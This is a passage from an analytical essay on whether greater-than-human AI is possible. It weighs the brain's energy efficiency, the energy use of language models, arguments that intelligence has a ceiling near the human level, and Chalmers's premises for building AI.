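The brain performs far fewer operations than that. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, puts the number of synapses, the contacts between neurons, at 10^14 to 10^15, and the average firing rate at 0.7 pulses per second. That makes 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic events per second. Each event therefore uses 3 × 10^−14 to 3 × 10^−13 joules, or 10 million to 100 million times the Landauer limit.

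Gaps of this size are why some people call the brain wasteful. In late 2021 Yudkowsky put the gap at a factor of about a million, which Cannell disputed in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). The calculation above treats each synaptic event as erasing a single bit. If a synapse does much more than that each time, the brain is less wasteful than it looks.

### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

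*Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022) breaks efficiency into several measures: operations per joule, operations per cubic millimetre, delay on learned tasks, the size and step count of circuits for basic tasks, and the amount of data needed to learn. Cannell names a sixth, how well the learned software suits important tasks, but doesn't analyse it. He judges the brain's circuits mainly by tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. He accepts that the case against the brain is "quite strong" for newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers.

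His energy estimate begins with reliability. A bit held by barely more than the Landauer energy is useless, because heat flips it almost half the time. By his figures the error rate is still about 1 per cent at 0.1 electronvolts, so a dependable bit needs about 1 electronvolt. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules, about 50 times the Landauer limit.)

Cannell treats each synaptic event as an analogue multiplication, in which the strength of the connection scales the incoming signal, with a precision of about 8 bits, or one part in 256. The signal consists of many charged particles. If N particles carry it and each behaves randomly, their number fluctuates by about √N, so the signal has only about √N distinguishable levels. Distinguishing 256 levels takes around 65,000 particles. Cannell estimates about 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each, or roughly 10,000 electronvolts per multiplication.

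The last part is wiring. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which spends about one reliable bit's worth of energy to pass a bit to the next. That comes to about 10^−19 joules per bit per nanometre. If the brain has around a billion metres of wiring, carrying 10 bits per second on average, the wiring needs at least

> 10 × 10^18 × 10^−19 = 1 watt.

The table combines Cannell's costs with Olin-Ammentorp's range for the number of synaptic events.

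| What one synaptic event must pay for | Least energy (joules) | The brain's actual use, as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10^−21 | 10 million to 100 million |
| One reliable bit at 1 electronvolt | 1.6 × 10^−19 | 180,000 to 1.8 million |
| An 8-bit analogue multiplication | 1.6 × 10^−15 | 18 to 180 |
| The multiplication and a share of the wiring | 3 × 10^−15 to 1.6 × 10^−14 | 9 to 18 |

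Cannell concludes that a brain of this size is within about a factor of ten of the limit. Most of the gap disappears when he replaces a single bit with an 8-bit analogue multiplication in the calculation.

That step depends heavily on the assumed precision. Measurements of synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, suggest about 5 bits. Five bits means 32 levels, which takes about 1,000 particles instead of 65,000. This lowers the minimum energy for a multiplication by a factor of 64, so the brain's synapses would use roughly 1,000 to 12,000 times the minimum. Cannell replies that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn, and that the most precise synapses account for most of the average energy use. But if 5 bits is more accurate, his conclusion depends almost entirely on the 1 watt for wiring.

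Cannell wants to infer from this how fast AI will progress. If hardware could improve a millionfold beyond the brain, there would be room for about twenty more doublings after machines matched it. He reckons that is two decades of progress at the usual rate, or much less if intelligent machines did the engineering. If the brain is already near the limit, machines will use up most of the available improvement by the time they match it, and will improve beyond it more slowly. His argument is about Good's intelligence explosion, and he doesn't treat the brain's efficiency as a barrier to building the machines. He estimated that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could run about 1,000 brain-sized agents on about 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs), at a kilowatt or less per agent.

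### How well the physics held up

DaemonicSigil's *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) challenges the energy estimate at each stage. A reliable bit needs a large energy barrier, but a computer can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only the Landauer amount has to become heat. Nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analogue. The minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 2 × 8 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the thousands that Cannell allows. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever launched it could recover the launch energy by slowing it down at the other end.

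Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which, like brains, turn all the energy of each bit into heat. Reversible computers, which would avoid most erasures, might never be practical at room temperature, and hardly anyone is working on them. He also thought the figure of 0.32 electronvolts ignored the wiring and components of any multiplier someone could build. These are reasonable points about the hardware of the next few decades, but they don't make the limit thermodynamic. When another commenter complained that he kept leaving out the word "conventional", Cannell agreed that he should be more careful.

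Cannell made one of the most detailed arguments for the brain's efficiency, but he rejects the optimal-brain claim. In the same discussion, he denied having claimed that nobody could ever build a more efficient device than the brain, and said that reversible or quantum computers obviously could be more efficient eventually. When another commenter took his headline claim to be that AI can't reach extreme superhuman levels because humans are already near the cap, he replied, "I certainly don't believe that". Elsewhere in the thread, he gave about 2048 as his date for a singularity.

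In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered money for checking Cannell's analysis, which he had found persuasive but couldn't assess himself. One participant asked how the brain could be anywhere near the limit when about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry each signal across a synapse and the cell has to pump them back. Cannell replied that precision requires large numbers of particles. That explains why an analogue synapse needs many molecules, but not why a computer would have to do the same job in an analogue way.

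Other entrants challenged Cannell's claim about wiring. One, spxtr, calculated the losses in 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable. If 1 watt goes in, less than a tenth of it comes out at the far end, and the rest becomes heat. But the cable could carry up to 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is only about 0.05 femtojoules (0.05 × 10^−15 joules) per bit per millimetre. Cannell's lower bound was about 10 femtojoules, some 200 times higher. This shows that the bound isn't a law about wires in general, and Cannell later called his use of the word "fundamental" regrettable. The example doesn't show that the wires in a brain or a chip can do as well, because they have to be much thinner than the cable.

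Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, examined energy losses in thin wires in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to stand out from the noise in a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in charging a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the losses are about (500/0.7)², or half a million, times larger than they need to be. Byrnes describes several ways to reduce them, including tiny voltage converters and mechanical switches. He thinks at least some of these face no fundamental obstacle, though he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon. He thinks it is mostly a coincidence that real chips come close to Cannell's bound.

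*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) named four winners, including DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he had become "much more skeptical" and that the tile model was probably invalid, though he still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible. He described himself as a layman, so the calculations deserve more weight than his verdict. Based on those calculations, Cannell's claim is plausible for familiar kinds of hardware, but he has not identified a physical law that stops machines from doing better.

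### What language models use

Brains and AI models now do some of the same work, so researchers can compare their energy use without first deciding how much computation a synapse does. People speak at about 200 words per minute, and Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a brain running on 20 watts therefore uses 6 joules per word. Language models produce tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and he assumes two tokens per word.

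*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates 0.37 joules per output token for a model with 120 billion parameters, or about 0.75 joules per word. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports measurements of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token, or 0.7 to 14 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared twelve models running on recent GPUs with human speakers and found that the models used clearly less energy per word.

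Energy per word is a poor basis for comparing models with brains, however, because some models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the number of tokens per attempt varied by a factor of 6 to 14, and energy per token by a factor of 3 to 10. Only six of the 42 reasoning configurations were among the most capable for the energy they used. A model that writes 10,000 tokens at 0.37 joules each uses 3,700 joules, about as much as a brain uses in three minutes. Whether the model is more efficient than a brain depends on how long a person would need to solve the same problem.

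The models also depend on serving many people at once. Loading a model's parameters from memory takes a lot of energy, and a GPU can share that cost among the requests it handles together. If loading costs k and each request adds m, the energy per token for b requests is about

> (mb + k)/b = m + k/b.

The second term almost vanishes when a machine handles many requests together, but the full k would apply to a machine that served one person at a time. The brain avoids this problem because its synapses store information where they use it. Olin-Ammentorp estimates their total capacity at 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times that of the largest AI processor in his survey.

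The brain has a much clearer energy advantage in learning. A human body uses about 100 watts, or about 22 megawatt-hours over 25 years, which is roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. The largest training runs use billions of watt-hours, and each billion would sustain about 45 people for 25 years. But developers only have to train a model once, because they can then copy it.

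How much data machines need compared with people depends on the task. Cannell estimated in 2022 that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, had matched human champions at Go after about 40,000 games, no more than a professional might play in ten years, though it examined far more imagined positions per move than a person can. In image recognition, the best systems could match a trained human with about 100 labelled examples per category. In language, he expected models to need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person. He saw no evidence in these comparisons that the brain learns inefficiently, but that does not show that nothing could learn from less data.

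### Efficiency and ability

A system's operations per second equal its efficiency, in operations per joule, multiplied by its power in watts. A data centre with a thousandth of the brain's efficiency and five million times its power would therefore perform 5,000 times as many operations per second. Even if the brain were exactly at the Landauer limit, physics would rule out only machines that perform more bit erasures per second on the same 20 watts at the same temperature.

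The electricity wouldn't cost much either. Byrnes pointed out in the prize thread that a machine with human-level ability could use 1,000 times the brain's power and still cost less to run than a worker on his local minimum wage. That is 20 kilowatts, or $2 per hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell replied that the world produces less than 5 terawatts, which would support at most 250 million such machines. That would limit the number of machines, but not how intelligent each could be. He also noted that efficiency matters a great deal for robots, which have to carry their own power supply.

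Cannell's calculations suggest that more power could make an artificial brain faster. He estimates that one built from synapse-like components would use about 10 watts at the brain's own speed and about 10 kilowatts at 1,000 times that speed, which would fit forty years of thought into about two weeks. He worries that so much heat would be hard to remove from so small a space, but a quarter of a litre of water per second, warming by 10°C, would carry away 10 kilowatts. The larger difficulty is that nobody has built such hardware at the scale of a brain. Cannell thinks GPUs are poorly suited because they would spend most of their energy moving data and could run many copies of a brain-sized network more easily than one fast copy.

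Kokotajlo explains in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* why the brain's efficiency is weak evidence about what a machine needs. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of the brain were enough for human-level intelligence. Evolution would still have produced a small, intricate and efficient brain, because an animal with a brain ten times larger would need far more food and could hardly move. We would therefore expect the brain to be efficient whether or not an inefficient design could match it.

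Data is a harder case than energy, because for some tasks nobody can buy more of it. Kokotajlo sketches the argument for jobs such as running a company or leading an army, where a machine that learned slowly would make serious mistakes and the world might change before it had enough experience. He calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it yet. He hasn't checked its claims, some of them seem false to him, and he suspects that someone in 1895 could have made equally plausible arguments against flying machines, based on energy efficiency and flight control, and been wrong. The argument is also about how soon machines will be able to do these jobs, and it doesn't identify a minimum amount of data that a mind would need.

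On energy, a defender of the optimal-brain claim has to argue that more operations per second would not raise intelligence beyond the human level. The energy each operation uses doesn't affect whether that is true.

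## Does intelligence itself run out just above the human level?

Extra computing power would not make a machine more intelligent than people if intelligence had nothing further to achieve. Several writers have looked for such a limit in the nature of intelligence or in the problems it has to solve. The limit would support the optimal-brain claim only if it lay at the human level.

### Universal explainers

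The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks that people can understand anything that any mind could understand. The forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces the main passages from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In them Deutsch answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The argument goes roughly like this:

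1. The brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it could run any program.
2. If another mind can do something a brain can't, the difference must therefore lie in speed, memory or software.
3. People can add speed and memory, with pencils and notebooks or with computers.
4. People can create any explanation that another mind could create.
5. So no mind could understand something that people are unable to understand.

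The first premise is fairly safe, as long as we remember that no real brain has unlimited time or memory. The fourth is a conjecture. A computer can run any program it is given, but a person who explains something new has to invent the explanation, and being able to run a program doesn't guarantee being able to invent it. Deutsch's main defence is that a realm only superhumans could explain would amount to the supernatural. That doesn't seem to follow, because a theory might describe ordinary matter and still be too long and complicated for any human to discover.

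Even if all four premises are true, they show only that people and machines have the same range, meaning the set of things they could understand given unlimited time and memory. Premise A is about what a system can actually do, which also depends on time. In principle, a person and a computer could both check a proof with a billion steps. The person, checking one step per second without sleeping, would need about 32 years, while the computer could finish in seconds, so only the computer would have time to check a hundred more.

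The writer Gwern Branwen makes the same point with the example of an ant in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. An ant could perhaps understand human civilisation if it had galaxies of notebooks and billions of years. But no such ant will ever exist, and most of its understanding would be in the notebooks.

Towell points out in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that notebooks extend what a person can store but not how many things a person can consider at once, which he puts at about seven. There are about 1.5 × 10^15 ways to choose seven variables from 500, so considering every group at one per second would take 47 million years. No sensible method tries every group, but a machine that can take in all 500 variables together still has an advantage. Towell's example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule influence one another at the same time. Biologists with supercomputers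 worked on the problem for decades before Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold solved it.

Deutsch answers arguments from speed and memory in *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He says that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. Perhaps they can, but a person with that technology in their head would be superhuman by Vinge's definition, so Deutsch's answer implies that greater-than-human intelligence is possible.

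He also told Patel that a fully human intellect could probably run on an ape's brain, after intricate changes to its neurons, even though apes have far less memory. If universality made the human brain optimal, it would make the ape's brain optimal too.

A shared range doesn't make people equal in practice. Patel mentioned a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy and could not, for example, total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could learn about quantum computing. Deutsch thinks they could, because in nearly all cases what holds them back is software and culture. If so, people with the same range differ enormously in what they achieve, and a machine could surpass the best of them by just as much.

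Deutsch accepts that thinking machines are possible. In Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person*, he expects that people will one day understand how to program an AGI and thinks each one will be a person.

### Many dimensions

Deutsch's argument depends on ignoring time. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to this in his 2017 Technium essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, arguing that universal computers are equivalent only if they have infinite time and memory. His own argument against superhuman AI is that there are many kinds of thinking, which can't be ranked on a single scale. For example, a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly also argues that engineers always have to trade one quality against another, so no single machine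 will do everything people do better than they do it.

Kelly rejects the view that all intelligent beings have at least a rough place on one scale, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls the linear model. Rejecting that model doesn't support the optimal-brain claim, because that claim also compares people with other minds.

Kelly's point about trade-offs is more useful to a defender of the claim, but trade-offs hold between designs with the same resources. Suppose a brain divides its capacity among a thousand skills, and extra capacity always improves a skill. Improving one skill would then weaken another. A machine with a thousand times the capacity could give each skill as much as the brain has in total.

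The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a similar argument on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. No organism is the fittest in every environment, because it would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that no single network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor immense numbers and also plan world domination, because specialists would outcompete any generalist.

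This is a good reason to doubt that one system could be the best at everything. But a superhuman system only has to beat people, and it could do that while losing to a specialized program in each field. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2,882, and the top chess program of 2016 was rated 3,358. A general-purpose system that played at 3,100 would usually beat Carlsen and usually lose to that program.

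Hoel first published his essay in 2017 and has since added that he expects AI with human-level generality in his lifetime, though he still thinks "true superintelligence is impossible". He defines superintelligence as something that would at least make humans look like children. A machine somewhat better than the best people at nearly everything would not meet that definition, but it would make premise A true.

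### No free lunch

Hoel's argument takes its name from the no-free-lunch theorems. François Chollet had used these theorems more directly in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, where he wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", because no algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems.

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version for search problems. Let a problem f give a score to each of a finite number of possible solutions. An algorithm tests m solutions, never the same one twice, and sees a list of scores d. For any two algorithms a and b,

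> Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where each sum runs over every possible f. Averaged over all possible problems, a clever search therefore does no better than a random one.

The reason is easier to see with predictions. Three coin tosses can produce eight sequences. Each of the four possible opening pairs is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another, so a rule that predicts the third toss from the first two is right for exactly one of them. Every such rule, however sophisticated, is therefore right for four of the eight sequences.

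The theorem assumes that all problems count equally. If that were true, a coin that had come up heads a thousand times in a row would be as likely to come up tails next as heads. Almost none of the possible sequences have any pattern. Fewer than 1 in 10^30 sequences of 1,000 tosses have a description shorter than 900 bits. AISafety.info makes the same objection, that the theorems hold only over the set of all possible sequences. Over that set, a person, a lizard and a random guesser do equally well, so the theorems can't show that people in particular have reached a limit.

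In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky compares predictors by how many of the patterns found in the real world they can learn. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is perfect for one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession can learn any fixed bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of

> (M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

of coming up heads, which is about 67 per cent after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin repeats heads, tails, tails over and over, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one third for heads, while a person notices the cycle and predicts every toss. Above the person, Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones.

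No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but it is easy to construct a physically possible system that predicts better than a person. Suppose a simple program turns one of about a million starting numbers into a sequence of heads and tails that looks random. A computer that has the program can try every starting number. After 40 tosses, there is only about a one-in-a-million chance that any wrong number still fits, so the computer can predict the rest of the sequence. An unaided person would still be right half the time. This is a narrow skill, but the no-free-lunch theorems don't prevent a system from having a great many such skills.

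Chollet also argued that every intelligent system we know is specialised, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky replied that people solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, since people have walked on the Moon. He also expected that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to fly aircraft. Chollet may still be right that human intelligence is specialised compared with all possible minds, but that would count against the optimal-brain claim, because it leaves room for a less specialised mind.

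A stronger theorem might better support the optimal-brain claim. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the existing theorems as uninteresting, because nobody needs a mind that does well in every environment, but raises the possibility that doing well in most environments is also very hard. This is a conjecture, and it would support the claim only if the difficulty became insurmountable at the human level.

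The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, though not with its title. He accepted that people who changed history seldom did so through intelligence alone. Unlike Chollet, he thinks scientific progress is accelerating, because scientists use its results to make more progress. Physicists use computer simulations, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Barak expected an algorithm to reach an IQ of 300 soon, "or whatever the maximum possible value is". He also thought that simulating a larger and faster population of average humans would speed up discovery. He doubts that "intelligence" is a helpful way to think about the risks of technology, but he doesn't suggest that humans are at the limit of intelligence.

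### Problems that are hard for everyone

Another argument relies on computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, each extra item roughly doubles the work for the best known exact methods. A machine a million times as fast as another could then handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. If most important problems are like this, even a far more powerful mind would get only slightly further than we do.

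The writer and futurist Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to the design of minds, in blog posts that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length. He reckoned that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from the square root of 2, about 1.41, which is roughly 70 per cent of 2. But that calculation assumes the team could design only a mind as intelligent as itself, in which case it could not have built the first AI.

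Naam's second post avoids this problem by assuming that designers with an intelligence of 1 can create a mind with an intelligence of 2. If each generation has the same amount of time, a designer with intelligence I can then create one with

> 2√I.

The sequence runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and levels off at 4. If the difficulty grows exponentially, the formula becomes 2 + ln I, and the sequence levels off at about 3.15. "Intelligence" here means the ability to do AI research, so the numbers are only illustrative. They support Naam's conclusion that growth need not accelerate without limit, but in both cases intelligence ends well above its starting level.

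Naam was arguing against a sudden and unlimited takeoff. He returned to self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Gwern reconstructs a more general argument from the earlier posts. The argument is that most important tasks are computationally hard, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and solving those brings only slightly larger rewards. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks each premise is doubtful or false.

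One of his replies is that hardness results usually concern exact solutions in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. No known method solves every large case quickly, yet researchers have found the best route through 85,900 locations. By 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. An agent can often find a good enough answer long before it could find a perfect one.

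Small gains can also bring large rewards, especially in competition. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of turns. A program that efficiently skips lines that can't affect its choice examines roughly √35, or six, moves per turn. Making the program a thousand times as fast therefore adds fewer than four turns to how far ahead it can look, but that is enough to see many traps that the slower player will walk into.

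Chess ratings show how such advantages add up. With the ratings given earlier, the expected score of the 2016 program against Carlsen at his peak is

> 1/(1 + 10^((2,882 − 3,358)/400)) ≈ 0.94 points per game.

If the program won 94 per cent of games and lost the rest, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. The search problem is exponentially hard for both players, yet one of them nearly always wins.

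Gwern also answers Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, who argued that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so the people who work on them will always have work. Gwern replies that these problems are hard for people too. Machines have since begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* reports that an AI model disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture.

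The investor Martin Casado comes closer to claiming impossibility. According to Shapira, in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, Casado thinks parts of the universe are so hard to simulate that a superhuman AI engineer may be impossible. Human engineers can't simulate the universe either. They design bridges and engines with approximations, and a machine could outperform them by using better approximations.

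The gap between mice and people is another reason to doubt that computational hardness stops progress at the human level. By Gwern's figures, a house mouse has 71 million neurons and a human has about 1,200 times as many. If each further step doubled the computation required, the extra neurons would allow only about ten steps, yet people have language and algebra and mice don't. The two species differ in more than neuron count, but if hard problems left that much room for improvement between mice and people, anyone who claims they leave none above people needs to explain why. Gwern illustrates this with a parable in which a worm with 302 neurons uses complexity theory to argue that nothing could be much better than a worm.

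### Tasks with a ceiling

Some tasks have a ceiling that people have already reached. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine will do better. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think some more important tasks are similar. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance makes some errors unavoidable in these tasks, and that people are already close to that minimum.

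Forecasters are often judged by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, the best forecast is 0.7, and its expected score is

> 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

If the evidence supports a 70% chance of an event, a forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.6 is ten percentage points out but can expect 0.22, and it would take a large number of forecasts to detect the difference. Even a perfect mind couldn't expect a score below 0.21 on the same evidence.

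However, it might have better evidence. Suppose that, of the events people judge 70 per cent likely, half actually have a 90 per cent chance and half have a 50 per cent chance. A forecaster who could tell them apart would expect an average score of 0.17. Events that look like pure chance to one forecaster may be partly predictable to another who has read or noticed more, so we can't tell from a record of human errors how much of the error is unavoidable.

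An experiment on persuasion gives some reason to doubt the other prediction. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz for money while either a language model or a human paid to succeed tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. The language model was more successful, and people it persuaded to answer wrongly earned less. The stakes were small, and persuading someone to give up their savings or their freedom may be much harder.

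If enough intellectual tasks were capped, no machine could outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks, which could support the optimal-brain claim. But a defender would have to show that a substantial share of intellectual work is capped like noughts and crosses. Narayanan and Kapoor don't argue this, and they accept that machines are far better than people at chess.

Others think the limit is on what intelligence can accomplish. Kelly calls the belief that progress needs only more intelligence "thinkism". He argues that nobody could cure ageing just by thinking about the existing literature, because researchers need new experiments, and those take time. Noahpinion describes a more radical hypothesis, that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, which some people have proposed because powerful AI has changed daily life so little. Both ideas are about how much a superhuman mind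 would change the world. The Noahpinion article also says that people have already invented machines smarter than themselves.

### Where the curve flattens

Diminishing returns don't always lead to a ceiling. Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If he is right, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so further gains require steeply more resources but have no upper limit. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes Altman's remark and disputes the assumption that intelligence is a quantity at all.

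A curve with an asymptote does level off. Let r stand for resources, and suppose that

> intelligence = L × r/(r + k).

Intelligence never reaches the ceiling L, however large r becomes, but the formula doesn't show where people are on the curve. They could be at 99 per cent of L or at 1 per cent.

Kelly argues that intelligence must have a limit because everything else in the physical universe does, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He offers no evidence that we are. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective answered a similar argument by pointing out that speed also has a limit, the speed of light. The fastest sprinters reach about 12 metres per second, and light is 25 million times as fast.

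Chollet comes closer than Kelly to claiming that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) calls for a definition that would let researchers compare AI systems with each other and with humans. In a later post that Towell quotes, Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio measures how efficiently a system turns experience into models it can use in new situations. Chollet compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which brings smaller gains as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. By Towell's account, he believes human intelligence is already close to the bound.

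If people convert experience into skill at 90 per cent of the best possible rate, no system can be more than about 11 per cent better at it. Chollet treats speed, memory and recall as separate from intelligence and thinks people can get most of their benefits from external tools. But a machine with far more of all three could still be more able than a person, even if it learned less efficiently.

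It is also unclear that people are so close to the bound. Towell cites the human score of about 85 per cent on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet designed to measure this kind of learning, and the much lower scores of AI systems when Towell wrote. But scoring 85 per cent on a test doesn't mean people learn at 85 per cent of the best possible efficiency. In the example of the random-looking sequence, a learner that has the program needs about 40 tosses to find the pattern, and an unaided person may never find it. Towell concludes that human learning is close to optimal only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. He overstates the case when he says the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees this, because the theorem is about all possible problems rather than the ones our world contains. His point about inherited biases doesn't depend on the theorem.

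Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *My Childhood Role Model* that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, which seems large to us, is tiny in the space of possible brain designs. He thinks a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two apart. If the human range is that narrow, a limit on intelligence just above it would be a remarkable coincidence.

A defender can reply that if the curve has flattened, it's no coincidence that humans are just below the limit, because very different designs would all end up there. If so, small differences between brains should make almost no difference to what people can do. But Gwern notes that people differ greatly in what they accomplish, even when their brains differ so little that researchers struggle to see the differences on scans. Effort and luck explain some of that variation, but if even part of it comes from the brain, the curve is still rising at the human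 level.

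## Does the brain's existence show that such a machine can be built?

The unreachable-technology claim is hard to defend because it rules out ever building such a machine. People could fail for two centuries and succeed in the third. Any obstacle would also have to block every route, including programming a mind, training one, copying one and altering a living brain.

The human brain is the obvious evidence against the unreachable-technology claim, because physical processes have already produced human-level intelligence at least once. A defender of the claim has to explain why people can't do something similar and then go a little further.

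### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out this reasoning in numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to identify the error. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Premise B is about AI+. He gives two arguments that people will create AI and a third that they will then go on to create AI+.

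The emulation argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

A machine here is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart do. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. A whole brain emulation would do this for a particular person's brain.

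Defeaters, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban, stop people from using a capacity they have. Chalmers thinks they are the most likely reason for a singularity not to happen, but they don't count against premise B. He admits that a shortage of resources isn't always clearly a defeater, because a permanent shortage of something essential could mean that people never had the capacity.

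The first premise would be false if something non-physical steered the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical does this. Some philosophers reject the third premise because an emulation might lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, as premise A does.

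He supports the second premise by saying that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defends a similar principle, the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary computer can compute any function that a physical system can. But Fox's reasoning allows the computer exponentially more time than the system takes. Writing down the general quantum state of just 300 two-state particles takes 2^300 (about 10^90) numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will emulate a brain that way.

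An emulation therefore needs a coarser description that still captures whatever matters for thought. One probably exists. Brains keep working while heat jostles their molecules and cells replace their proteins, so thinking can't depend on the exact state of every particle. Neuroscientists would have to work out how coarse the description can be, and some people deny that any mathematical model would be good enough.

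The evolution argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did so, people can produce AI.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

Engineers can plan ahead, which evolution could not, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster than evolution did. They need not copy the brain or repeat the steps by which it evolved.

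Both arguments stop at the human level. Chalmers gets from there to AI+ with the extension argument:

1. If there is AI, people will produce it by an extendible method.
2. If they do, they will have the capacity to extend the method.
3. Extending it will yield AI+.

Chalmers defines an extendible method as one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. The second and third premises follow from that definition, so the argument depends on the first. Having children already creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't an extendible method, because no improvement in how people conceive children will make them geniuses. Emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, and he expects emulations to help people find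 an extendible method.

In a post published by IEET, a critic who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk complained that he neither defined his terms nor gave reasons for his premises. Chalmers's paper does both, but it supports the extension premise mostly by comparing AI with other software, which programmers can nearly always improve.

Chalmers mentions two ways to resist. One is the optimal-brain claim, and the other is that people's ability to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level. Someone who holds the unreachable-technology claim and accepts that people will build human-level AI can use only the second. Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

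### Possible to exist, possible to make

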